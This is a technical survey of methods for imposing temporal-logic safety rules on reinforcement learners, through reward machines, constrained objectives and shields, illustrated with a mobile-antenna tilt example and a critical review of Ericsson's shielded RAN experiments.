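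The long-run average reward per step ranks the two tilts correctly. A's expected average is 0.9 and B's is 0, which are their probabilities of keeping the rule forever. Alur and colleagues prove that an average reward works for every rule of the form "never do this" or "eventually reach that".

A reward machine does not work for "always eventually capacity is 4" if its only inputs are the facts in the formula. A cell that returns to level 4 once a year is certain to satisfy this formula. But a machine that rewards time at level 4 gives this cell a much lower average reward than a cell with a 90% chance of staying at level 4 and a 10% chance of never reaching it. Alur and colleagues show that every machine of this kind ranks some pair of policies wrongly.

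*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves this with machines that also read the MDP's states and actions. Such a machine gives a reward of 1 per step only when the learner has settled into one of a listed set of loops that satisfy the formula. The construction covers all of LTL and does not need the transition probabilities. To find the best policy, the learner solves a sequence of discounted problems. It is certain to reach that policy only in the limit, so no one can be sure after any finite number of steps that its current policy is close to the best.

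An operator may not want the average reward, even though it is the more faithful translation of the rule. Over a trial of ten steps, B is slightly safer, with a 9.6% chance of lowering capacity compared with 10% for A. A discount factor of 0.9 gives most weight to roughly the next ten steps, which is why B scores higher under it. The average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time, so a certain fall tomorrow counts as no worse than a certain fall in ten years.

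### Scores for near misses

A reward of 1 for satisfying a formula gives a learner little information if it rarely succeeds. One remedy is a robustness score, which measures how well a run satisfies the formula, as in signal temporal logic. In 2016, Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta proposed using such a score as the reward. For the capacity rule, the score depends only on the worst step, so a run with ten falls of one level scores −1, the same as a run with one such fall. The learner gets the score only when the run is over, so it must infer which action was responsible.

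*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes monitors that output a graded reward at every step. Each fact has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. "Not p" is worth 1 minus the value of p, and "p and q" is worth the lower of the two values. The monitor evaluates "always p" as the lowest value of p so far and "eventually p" as the highest. It stores these running values in registers, and its size grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. If the run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of 0 or less for the rest of the run, regardless of what the other formulas would have contributed.

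If the value of "capacity is at level 4" is the level divided by 4, the run 2, 3, 4 produces rewards of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for "eventually capacity is at level 4". A yes/no monitor would produce 0, 0 and 1. Grading is less useful for the capacity rule because, even while a cell's capacity holds steady, any drop would violate the rule, so the score gives no warning before the first fall.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their graded monitors with yes/no monitors and with the hand-written rewards that came with 12 standard simulated tasks. They measured task completion at the end of each episode, using a score that the learner never saw, and averaged it over the whole of training. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

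| Task | Hand-written reward | Yes/no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt (a test of side effects) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

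The graded monitor beat the yes/no monitor on all 12 tasks except Frozen Lake, but the hand-written reward did best of the three on nine tasks. This may be partly because some hand-written rewards use facts about the environment that the learner cannot observe, whereas the monitors used only the learner's observations and actions.

### What the designer gains and loses

All of these methods still train on a reward, which they derive from the rule. The designer gains a program that supplies the memory and the rewards, a formula that can be reused on another network, and a way to check the finished policy without relying on the reward.

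However, designers still have to do much of the tuning. In the pole-balancing task of Adalat and Belardinelli, someone had to choose how to score "balanced" (1 when the pole is upright, falling steadily to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians) and how to weight the task's two formulas (2 and 4). If an operator adds the derived reward to an existing one, the result depends on the relative weights of the two rewards, just as it depended on the size of a penalty. The learner still discovers most violations by committing them.

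A convenient reward language may also lack a feature needed to express a rule. Olivieri and colleagues let designers write arithmetic conditions directly into formulas, using a logic from Geatti and colleagues. The original logic has a term for a variable's next value, which makes it possible to write the monotonicity rule as a single clause. Olivieri and colleagues removed this term to keep the translation tractable, and considered it "neither natural nor beneficial for reward specification". The capacity rule is a counterexample, since without the term the designer would have to go back to adding the change in capacity to the state.

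Olivieri and colleagues did make progress on rare rewards in their experiments. They combined the copied transitions described above with hindsight experience replay, in which the learner treats the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal, so that it learns something from every attempt. They used this combination to train a simulated car to carry out sequences of manoeuvres in a parking lot. On the hardest of four tasks, the car learned a successful policy only with both methods together.

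### Keeping an existing reward

Ericsson's proposal was to keep the operator's reward and add the rule to it. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2025), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, take up this version of the problem. Among the policies most likely to satisfy a formula, they look for the one with the highest ordinary return. In training, the learner maximises

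ordinary return + λ × formula score

where the formula score comes from visits to the automaton's accepting states. If the best policies beat all others on this score by at least ε, and the ordinary reward per step lies between R_min and R_max, any λ above (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)) guarantees that the formula comes first. With a reward range of 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that means a λ above 1,000. In practice nobody knows ε, so Shah and colleagues tune λ by trial and error. Their constraint is therefore a weighted reward too.

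The paper contributes cycle experience replay, a method that rewards partial progress. In a task called Flat World, a learner has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one, and it can collect ordinary reward in small purple regions. Without shaping, it receives no reward from the formula until it has visited all three regions. With cycle experience replay, a program lists the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state. After each attempt, it picks the route on which the learner got furthest and rewards each completed stage. A run that reaches red and then green, but never yellow, receives 1/3 for each of the two stages it completed.

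The other two tasks used simulated robots. In Zones, the robot has to keep visiting four coloured areas, and in Buttons it has to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The main baseline used the same automaton without payments for partial progress. Shah and colleagues report the average number of visits to an accepting state, which for these tasks is roughly the number of completed rounds:

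| Training method | Flat World | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle experience replay | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Baseline with both rewards | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Baseline with the formula reward only | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The baseline with both rewards ignored the formula and collected more ordinary reward, 103 against 45 in Flat World and 119 against 30 in Buttons. Two methods based on robustness scores, one from Li and colleagues, completed no rounds in either robot task.

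The choice of λ had a large effect. In Flat World, the learner completed no rounds on average at λ = 100 or 200. At 300 and 400 it completed about two, but its ordinary reward was roughly half as high. An operator who set λ slightly too low would get a policy that achieves high ordinary reward without following the rule.

Rewards for partial progress help when a learner has to reach a goal. They don't help with the capacity rule, because its monitor starts in an accepting state, so there is no progress to reward.

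### Separating safety from progress

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) treats safety as a constraint instead of weighing it against progress. The constraint comes from the automaton transitions after which the task can no longer succeed, and the remaining transitions become subgoals. For each action, the learner estimates the future reward for completing the task and, separately, the lowest safety score in the rest of the run, which is negative if a violation occurs. It then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated lowest safety score is above 0.

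They tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. One baseline was a reward machine that ended the run at a violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learned a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracted 1,000 for every unsafe step. The table averages the results for the three robots. It gives the success rate, followed by the reward, which is the number of steps out of 1,000 that the robot spent near the final goal:

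| Task | Automaton-constrained Q-learning | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94%; 733 | 96%; 32 | 0%; 32 |
| Two goals in any order | 97%; 727 | 90%; 263 | 21%; 142 |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 93%; 788 | 8%; 14 | 3%; 1 |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 82%; 482 | 0%; 0 | 1%; 0 |
| Repeated loop, avoiding a region | 74%; 2 | 0%; 0 | 0%; 0 |

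The logical options succeeded about as often as the new method on tasks without a forbidden region, but almost never on tasks with one. This suggests that, in these tasks, even a penalty of 1,000 per step did not teach the learner to stay safe. The reward machine's results are weaker evidence about the effect of ending runs at a violation, because it also mostly failed on the tasks without a forbidden region.

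When Manganaris and colleagues constrained the usual discounted sum of costs instead of the lowest safety score, average success on tasks with a forbidden region fell from 75% to 5%. They argue that a learner can more easily predict whether a violation will ever happen than how much cost will accumulate.

In a random environment, though, the constraint can accept a policy that sometimes breaks the rule, because it limits only the expected value of the lowest score. If a policy's lowest score is +1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the 10% that break the rule, the expected value is 0.8, which is well above 0, so the constraint accepts the policy. For a mobile network with random traffic, a designer would need to estimate the probability of a violation instead. The method also takes its main reward from the automaton, so an operator with an existing reward would have to add it.

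### Learning from recorded runs

An operator may prefer a learner that never experiments on the network and trains only on logs. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a rule to this kind of training. Their policies are sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a recorded run of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts the next word. During training, the model generates sample runs, and a differentiable version of the monitor estimates the probability that they satisfy the formula. The model then minimises

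α × (−log of that probability) + (1 − α) × prediction error

The test used a small grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on a bomb. One model, the Decision Transformer, hit a bomb every time when trained without the rule. Values of α up to 0.4 made no difference. At 0.6 the model avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it reached a goal safely every time. A second model, the Trajectory Transformer, improved much less. It avoided the bombs in 50% of runs, up from 35%, and reached a goal safely in 5%, up from 2%.

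These results come from three training runs per setting on one small grid, so they show that the method can work, but not how reliably. The method is attractive to a network operator because the learner gets a signal about the rule without causing any new falls in capacity. But α needs tuning, just as λ does, and the evidence about safety is only as reliable as the model's predictions of how the network would behave.

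### How much experience a guarantee takes

An operator will want to know when the learner has had enough experience, however the rule enters training. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask for a guarantee that, after a certain number of samples, the learner has, with a chosen level of confidence, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within a chosen margin of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on the confidence, the margin, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always settled whether the formula is true.

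"Capacity never falls, for ever" does not meet this condition, because a fall may still come after any number of steps. Suppose a cell has two tilts. One never lowers capacity, the other lowers it with probability p at each step, and the learner does not know which is which. Until it sees a fall, it cannot be sure which tilt is safe. The argument of Yang and colleagues gives a lower bound on the number of samples N that the learner needs to choose correctly with probability 1 − δ:

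N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million, so no fixed number is enough for every p. The learner cannot ignore very small risks either, because over unlimited time the bad tilt is still certain to break the rule. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no learner can have this guarantee for safety rules in general.

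Limiting each episode to 50 steps removes the difficulty, because the rule then applies only to those steps. If p, the chance per step that the bad tilt causes a fall in the indicator, is one in a million, the bad tilt breaks the rule with probability 0.005%. Either tilt is then acceptable to an operator who allows a margin of 5%. The learner only has to detect risks above about 0.1% per step. If it tries a tilt with that risk for 2,900 steps, it has a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

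Those 2,900 steps amount to about 58 episodes, and the learner needs that many however long each episode is. If the rule has to hold for a year, the learner needs 58 years of experience with that tilt on one cell, or a year on 58 cells that behave alike. A time limit therefore makes a guarantee possible in principle, but a guarantee can still be impractical if the limit is long.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms and found that the algorithms needed many more samples as p became smaller. They mention prior knowledge of the environment as one way around the limit. If engineers know that any tilt that can lower capacity has at least a 1% chance of doing so at each step, about 300 steps without a fall are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a tilt can't lower capacity, even for a rule with no time limit.

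These guarantees cover only the trained policy, not the learner's behavior during training. In the two-tilt example, the learner identifies the bad tilt by observing that capacity falls.

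## Blocking actions so that the learner can explore inside the bounds

A shield can prevent falls from the first step of training if it has a model of what each action might do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from a temporal-logic formula and a rough model.

### The model and the game

The model, called an abstraction, lists what may be observed after each action. It contains no rewards or probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. It must include everything the real system can do, but may also include things that never happen.

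The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The abstraction consists of little more than these ranges. It omits the heater's energy use, which the learner has to minimise.

A program combines the abstraction with the rule's monitor and treats the result as a game. A controller picks the actions, and an opponent picks each outcome from those the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the monitor never enters its "violated" state. Since the opponent can always pick the worst outcome, a winning strategy satisfies the rule whatever the real system does. The program computes the winning region, the set of game states from which the controller can always avoid a violation. The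 shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in this region.

For the tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield enforces two thresholds that do not appear in the formula. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate could bring the level to 100 before the valve may close again. For the same reason, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

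### Working backwards

A cell with four states shows how the program finds the winning region. In state A, capacity is 2 and the cell has two actions. One leads to B, where capacity is 3. From B, the cell can stay or move to D, where capacity is 4 and it can also stay. The other action from A leads to C, where capacity is also 3, but every action in C lowers it to 2.

A check that looks one step ahead permits both actions in A, because both raise capacity from 2 to 3. If the learner goes to C, the check then has no action left to permit. The program avoids this by starting with all the states in which the rule is still intact and repeatedly removing those with no safe way to continue:

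| Pass | States kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | Capacity has not yet fallen in any of them |
| First | A, B, D | Every action in C lowers capacity |
| Second | A, B, D | Each has an action that stays within the set |

The program stops when a pass removes no states. This must happen eventually because there are finitely many states and every earlier pass removed at least one. When the cell is in A, the shield now permits only the action that leads to B. In B, it permits both staying and climbing. Working backwards finds traps of any length, while looking two steps ahead would also have found C but would miss a trap that takes ten steps to close.

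### Before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. In preemptive shielding, the shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions and the learner picks one. In post-posed shielding, the learner picks any action, and the shield replaces it if necessary before it reaches the system. Post-posed shielding also works with a policy already trained without a shield.

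When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the blocked one. Suppose the learner is in A and picks the action to C, but the shield sends it to B, for a reward of 3. If the blocked action is credited with that reward, it looks as good as the action to B, and the final policy may well choose it. The designer can instead punish the blocked action, which discourages it without capacity actually falling. Even then, the final policy might still choose it, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

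The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first permitted one. This lets the learner update its estimates for several actions at once.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested these arrangements on small simulated problems. For the two grid worlds, a car and the water tank, the program built each shield in two seconds or less. In the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or, in the larger grid, another moving robot. Only unshielded learners had negative total rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

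On the larger grid, only a learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment for blocked ones found the best path. Shielded learners that submitted a single action, or that received punishments, settled on worse paths. Even when a shield leaves the best policy available, a learner may not find it in the time it has.

### What "explore freely" means

Ericsson's third claim was that the learner can explore freely once the rule is in place. For a shield built from the winning region, this means that the shield allows every policy that is certain to keep the rule, and no others. The proof assumes that the run starts inside the winning region.

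First, every available policy satisfies the rule. Permitted actions lead only to states in the winning region, none of which violates the rule. Each of these states has at least one permitted action, so the learner never gets stuck.

Second, every policy that is certain to keep the rule is still available. If a policy has some chance of taking a blocked action, the run could reach a state that the program removed. In a removed state, every action has some chance of leading to a violation or to a state removed in an earlier pass. Whatever the policy does from there, it has a positive probability of reaching a violation after finitely many steps, so it is not certain to keep the rule.

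The best policy the shield allows is therefore also the best policy that keeps the rule. In the four-state cell, with the level reached as the reward and γ = 0.9, a learner starting in A can go to B and stay there for a return of 30, or climb to D for a return of 39. The shield leaves this choice to the learner. The shield does not depend on the reward, so an operator can change the reward without rebuilding the shield.

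Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give the same result for MDPs in which the tolerated probability of violation is zero. The result also requires that the rule be a safety property and that the learner observe the monitor's state wherever the rule needs memory. The learning algorithm must converge on ordinary MDPs, because the system and its shield together form an ordinary MDP. Deep Q-learning, which Ericsson used, is not guaranteed to converge in general.

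The model also has to list exactly the moves that can occur. If it lists extra moves, the learner still obeys the rule but may lose good policies. Suppose the abstraction for the four-state cell records only capacity, so B and C merge into one state, "capacity 3". In the model, every action from that state might lower capacity, so the program removes it. Both actions in A lead to the merged state, so the program removes A too, and no shield exists for a cell that starts there. Yet the real cell could have gone safely through B to D. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given the abstraction, meaning that for every action it blocks, some system that fits the abstraction could break the rule.

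### Keeping the optimum of the original problem

A learner that explores freely inside the bounds may not find a policy as good as the best one it could have found without the rule. In the five-level cell, the shield removes the dipping route, and the learner's best return drops from 37 to 29.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when a learner under a rule can still find the optimum of the unrestricted problem. A supervisor disables actions based on the sequence of actions so far, so it may forbid an action on one visit to a state and allow it on another. Standard convergence proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every state. Chen proves that, in a known environment without randomness, a supervisor allows this if and only if every action in every non-goal state appears in at least one permitted sequence.

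In one of Chen's examples, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and may not move right twice in a row. The condition holds because the agent can reach any square by a route that allows it to move right next. In another example, the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. The agent can't enter the top row by moving down, so it can never move right there, and the condition fails.

The monotonicity rule doesn't meet Chen's condition whenever some action lowers capacity, because that action breaks the rule regardless of how the learner reached its current state. Operator B's throughput rule may meet the condition, because an action that prolongs a dip is acceptable early in the dip but not at the end.

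The optimal policy can remain available even when the condition fails. In the four-state cell, the shield never permits the action from A to C, but the best policy without the rule goes through B to D anyway. Chen defines preserving optimality as trying every action, which is stricter than keeping the best policy available. Meeting the condition also does not ensure that the learned policy follows the rule. An agent that finds the optimum of the unrestricted grid may move right twice in a row once someone removes the supervisor.

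Chen's supervisor enforces a rule about action sequences without needing a model of the environment. As a result, it does not plan ahead and can leave the agent with no permitted action, which ends the episode early.

### When the operator accepts some risk

The shields described so far, which Heck and colleagues call classical, block every action that might eventually lead to a violation, however unlikely. If evening traffic may lower capacity whatever the tilt, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. An operator might then accept, say, a 5% chance in each run that capacity falls.

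A simple way to allow some risk is a local cut-off, which blocks an action when the risk it adds at that step is too high. Ericsson's shield used a cut-off of 10%. But if a shield permits a 1% risk at every step, the chance of a violation over a 50-step run can reach 39%. The same shield would also block a single action with a 4% risk, even if the learner took no other risks and so stayed within the operator's 5% limit for the whole run.

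Heck and colleagues found both kinds of error in simulations. The table gives results for agents trained only for reward, with a limit of 5% per run. In each shielded column, the first figure is the chance of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed:

| Task | No shield | Classical shield | Local cut-off | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
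| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 5.0%; 85% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 0.1%; 21% | 5.0%; 26% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 0%; 16% | 5.0%; 26% |

In power management, the agent was as dangerous with the cut-off as it was without a shield. In the other three tasks, the cut-off blocked almost every action that carried any risk.

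To build the shield in the last column, a program starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's choices. It adds each choice to the permitted set and computes the highest risk that any policy could now incur. If this risk exceeds the limit, the program removes the choice. The permitted choices depend on the history of the run as well as the present state.

Even this shield blocks some policies that stay within the limit, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this general type can avoid doing so. Their counterexample has five states and works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. In an antenna version with a limit of 50%, traffic is heavy on half of all days and light on the other half. On each kind of day, the learner can choose a safe tilt or a risky one that is certain to lower capacity. A policy that takes the risky tilt on only one kind of day, either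 heavy or light, has a 50% chance of a fall in capacity and stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both has a 100% chance.

On a heavy day, the shield has a record of the learner choosing the risky tilt, but no information about what the learner would have done on a light day. If the shield blocks the tilt, it interferes with the first acceptable policy. If it allows the tilt on heavy days, it must block it on light days, which interferes with the second. A shield built from logs decides according to which kind of day comes first in the log. So once the tolerated risk is above zero, the learner is no longer free to explore within the bounds in the exact sense that held for the classical shield.

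### Carrying a risk budget

The shield lacks only one piece of information in this example, and the learner can supply it. In the method of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each state carries a budget, which is the highest probability of a violation that the learner may still run from there. The budget starts at the operator's limit. Whenever the learner acts, it also declares what its budget will be in each state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

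- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the present budget.
- No state's budget is lower than the smallest risk that any policy can achieve from that state.

In the antenna example, a learner with a budget of 0.5 can declare a budget of 1 for heavy days and 0 for light days, or the reverse. It must do so before it observes which kind of day it is. The shield can therefore rely on the declared budgets instead of guessing, and both acceptable policies remain available.

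The probability of a violation is at most p, during training as well as afterwards, because the average budget never rises above its starting value p. Once the rule is broken, the smallest achievable risk is 1, so every run with a violation has a budget of 1 at that point. If more than a fraction p of runs violated the rule, the average budget would be above p.

A learner with a risk budget of 5% may choose a policy with a 10% risk half of the time, so the method can also find the half-and-half mixture of a safe and a risky policy that no penalty could single out. More generally, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the program knows the smallest achievable risks exactly, the best policy in the enlarged problem is the best one within the risk limit. If the program has only upper bounds on those risks, the result approaches the best policy as the bounds tighten, provided that some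 policy has a risk below the limit.

For this the designer needs to know the probabilities of the possible moves, at least for the part of the system that affects safety, whereas a classical shield requires knowing only which moves are possible.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pacman whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even though it ignored the coins. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It also earned clearly more reward than two standard methods for constrained learning, one of which used a Lagrange multiplier. It was usually a little slower than an unshielded learner, and much slower in two tasks where the direct route to the goal ran close to lava and the learner had to find a way round.

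*SC2*, a later paper by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends the idea to rules that contain one probability inside another. Its test rule requires that, with probability at least q, the system always stays in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of never reaching an unsafe state. An operator could use such a rule to limit how often the network gets into a position where an engineer ought to take over. A single budget is not enough for these rules, so each state carries a probability for every probabilistic clause and a yes or no for every smaller statement in the rule.

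The paper again proves that the learner keeps the rule during training and that the best policy in the enlarged problem is also the best policy that keeps the rule. The experiments used q at 0.5 and 0.9 on four tasks, including the large Pacman, and show that training is feasible on problems of this size. They do not compare the method with any other, and the safety claim rests on the proof.

### Continuous indicators and deadlines

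The simplest way to shield a continuous indicator is to divide it into levels, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the litres in the tank. Heck and colleagues mention a more direct approach, which is a recent extension of classical shields to LTL modulo theories, the numerical form of LTL that Geatti and colleagues studied. This form has a term for a variable's next value, so the capacity rule can be written without levels.

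Working backwards is then difficult, because a continuous indicator has infinitely many values and the passes may never end. Suppose a measure of interference doubles at every step and must stay below 1. The first pass removes all values from 0.5 upwards, the next removes those from 0.25 upwards, and so on. Only 0 is safe, but the passes never finish removing the other values.

Deadlines counted in steps cause no such trouble, because the monitor can keep the count. Operator B allows throughput to stay low for at most five steps in a row. If recovery takes three steps and throughput is high again only after the third, the shield has to force recovery to begin after the third low step, because the next two steps will also be low. A check that looked only one step ahead would intervene after the fifth low step, which is too late.

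For continuous signals with deadlines, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses control barrier functions to correct the learner's action instead of consulting a list of permitted ones. A barrier function gives each state a number that is at least 0 as long as the system can still meet its requirements, and a controller keeps that number from becoming negative.

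In one study, a simulated robot has to visit moving targets on time, and the performance indicator is the spare time it has left. Suppose it has 30 steps to reach a charger 10 metres away. The charger may move away at up to 0.2 metres per step, so after 30 steps it could be 16 metres away. If the robot can move 1 metre per step but disturbances can slow it to 0.8, the journey takes up to 20 steps, which leaves 10 to spare. While there is plenty of spare time, the robot may go almost anywhere. As the spare time shrinks, a program makes the smallest correction to the learner's chosen velocity that keeps the spare time from running out too fast.

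In the first test, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of training episodes. In the second, it had to recharge and also visit two randomly moving targets in turn, staying at each for ten steps, and it succeeded in 95.2%. Most failures were late arrivals, which occur because the program may relax the constraint when the robot cannot move fast enough to satisfy it. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, but the bound depends on how far the program relaxed the constraint, which is not set in advance.

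The method suits a robot that can move in any direction at a known top speed, as assumed in the paper. It would be harder to apply to an antenna, because the barrier function requires a reliable estimate of how quickly an indicator can recover, and a cell's capacity also depends on traffic and on its neighbours' tilts.

### Why blocking cannot force progress

All of these methods enforce safety properties. The rules in *SC2* leave out "eventually", and Yüksel and colleagues allow it only with a time limit.

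Suppose the operator also wants capacity to reach 4 eventually, and the four-state cell is in B. A learner that stays in B forever violates this requirement, but no single step does, because the learner can always move to D on the next step.

A shield cannot prevent the learner from staying forever without also blocking some policies that reach level 4. For every number n, the policy "stay for n steps, then climb" reaches level 4. A shield that allows all of these policies has to permit staying at every step, so it also permits staying forever. It can still keep the learner out of states from which level 4 is unreachable.

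With a deadline of 20 steps, the shield can let the learner stay in B until one step remains and then force it to climb. But if each attempt to climb succeeds only half of the time, no deadline is certain to be met, so no classical shield exists. A learner that keeps trying is still certain to reach D eventually, and its chance of failing 20 times in a row is about one in a million, which a shield with a very small risk budget could allow.

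## What the antenna-tilt experiments found

A provably correct shield needs a model that lists everything the system can do. Ericsson had no such model of a mobile network, so the team behind the 2020 blog post built one from logged experience and tested the resulting shield on simulated antennas. Nikou and colleagues describe this work in full, and Nikou and Orlić (2021), in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*, give a shorter account of the same tool. (RAN stands for radio access network, the part of a mobile network that includes the antennas.)

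### The simulated city

The simulated city has seven base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users at random positions. The antennas stand 32 metres high and can tilt between 1 and 16 degrees. The simulator calculates how much each signal weakens on its way to a phone, using a standard formula for built-up areas. The learner observes a cell's tilt and between 15 and 45 indicators, and has the usual three tilt actions. Its reward is

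r = −log(1 + COV² + CAP² + QUAL²)

This reward can never be above 0, but the cumulative rewards that Nikou and colleagues report are positive and run to tens of thousands. The program must therefore have used a different reward, perhaps the same formula without the minus sign. The mismatch is reversed in Vannella and colleagues' paper, where the printed reward can never be negative but the average scores are. Readers can use Nikou and colleagues' totals to tell which of two runs scored higher, but not how good the network's coverage, capacity or quality was.

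### A small model for each specification

The tool works in five steps:

1. A learner trains in the simulator, and a program logs every state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program keeps only the indicators that the operator's formula names, sorts their values into bins, and builds a small MDP from the logged moves. Nikou and colleagues call this a companion MDP.
3. It labels each state of the companion MDP with facts such as "coverage is high".
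4. It translates the negation of the formula into an automaton, pairs this with the companion MDP, and searches the pairs for traces that violate the formula.
5. While the learner acts, the shield blocks any action with a 10% probability of leading to a violating trace.

If the search finds no safe trace at all, someone has to relax the formula.

Leaving out indicators makes the search feasible. With ten bins per feature, 16 features give 10¹⁶ states, while three give 1,000. But it can also hide risks. Suppose the formula includes only coverage and quality, so the companion MDP leaves out the tilt. If tilting further down ruins coverage 2% of the time when the beam is shallow and 30% of the time when it is steep, and 90% of the logged cases are shallow, the companion MDP gives a single risk of 4.8%. The shield then allows the action even at a steep tilt. Nikou and colleagues leave measuring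 the loss of accuracy to future work.

A model built from logs can also lack moves that are possible but never happened during logging. The proof for classical shields holds only if the model has no such gaps. The first learner explores without protection to produce the log, so the method needs a simulator or old network data.

### Safer states and a higher reward

Nikou and colleagues tried the tool with three formulas. These are the figures they report:

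| Measure | Without shield | With shield | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe states | 76% | 81.6% | First |
| Cumulative reward | 24,704 | 41,622.5 | First |
| Unsafe states | 994 | 639 | Not stated |

It is unclear which formula the unsafe-state counts belong to. They come directly after a discussion of the second formula, but Nikou and Orlić give the same counts next to a 68% improvement in reward, which matches the 68.5% for the first. The counts do not fit the first formula well. If 994 states were 24% of the total, the unshielded run had about 4,140 states, and if 639 were 18.4%, the shielded run had about 3,470. Either the two runs differed in length or the counts belong to another formula. Neither paper reports how much the results varied between training runs.

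A shield only removes options, so it cannot raise the best possible return. Since the shielded learner earned more reward, the unshielded learner must have been far below that maximum, either because it was still exploring or because it had settled on a poor policy.

Nikou and colleagues suggest that the shield raised the reward by keeping coverage and quality in desirable ranges. Both indicators are also part of the reward, so obeying the rule tended to raise it. The shield also drew on earlier training data that the unshielded learner may not have had. A fairer test would first train the unshielded learner on the same data, to separate the effect of the rule from that of extra experience. The experiment shows that a rule can help a weak learner, but it does not measure how much reward is lost when a rule conflicts with the reward, such as by forbidding a dip in capacity that would increase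 it.

With the shield on, 18.4% of states were still unsafe. The first formula begins with "always", so a single unsafe state violates it for the whole run. The share of runs that satisfied it could therefore be far below 81.6%, but Nikou and colleagues do not report that share in their paper. They nevertheless present their method as an approach for "guaranteeing safety". Ericsson's web page about the tool, *Demonstrating "Symbolic reinforcement learning for safe RAN control"*, describes safety as bounds on indicators that "guarantee that the performance is maintained" in a live network.

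The remaining unsafe states could have several causes. The shield allows actions with a risk just under 10%, the companion MDP may underestimate the risk, and some cells may start in an unsafe state. Nikou and colleagues note that the shield could block actions with any non-zero risk, but this would address only the first cause. Their evidence supports the claim that the shield reduces violations, but not that it guarantees safety. They list safety guarantees based on confidence in the model as future work.

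### The formulas and their English versions

Nikou and colleagues give an English version of each formula, and none of the three matches what they printed:

| English version | Printed formula | Formula that matches the English |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-interference ratio (SINR), coverage and quality are never degraded together | G(¬sinrLow ∧ quaHigh ∧ covHigh) | G ¬(sinrLow ∧ ¬quaHigh ∧ ¬covHigh) |
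| The antenna never overshoots, and eventually achieves high coverage and high quality | F covHigh ∧ F quaHigh ∧ F ¬osHigh | F covHigh ∧ F quaHigh ∧ G ¬osHigh |
| High coverage and high quality "over all futures" | G(F covHigh) ∧ F qualHigh | G(F covHigh) ∧ G(F qualHigh) |

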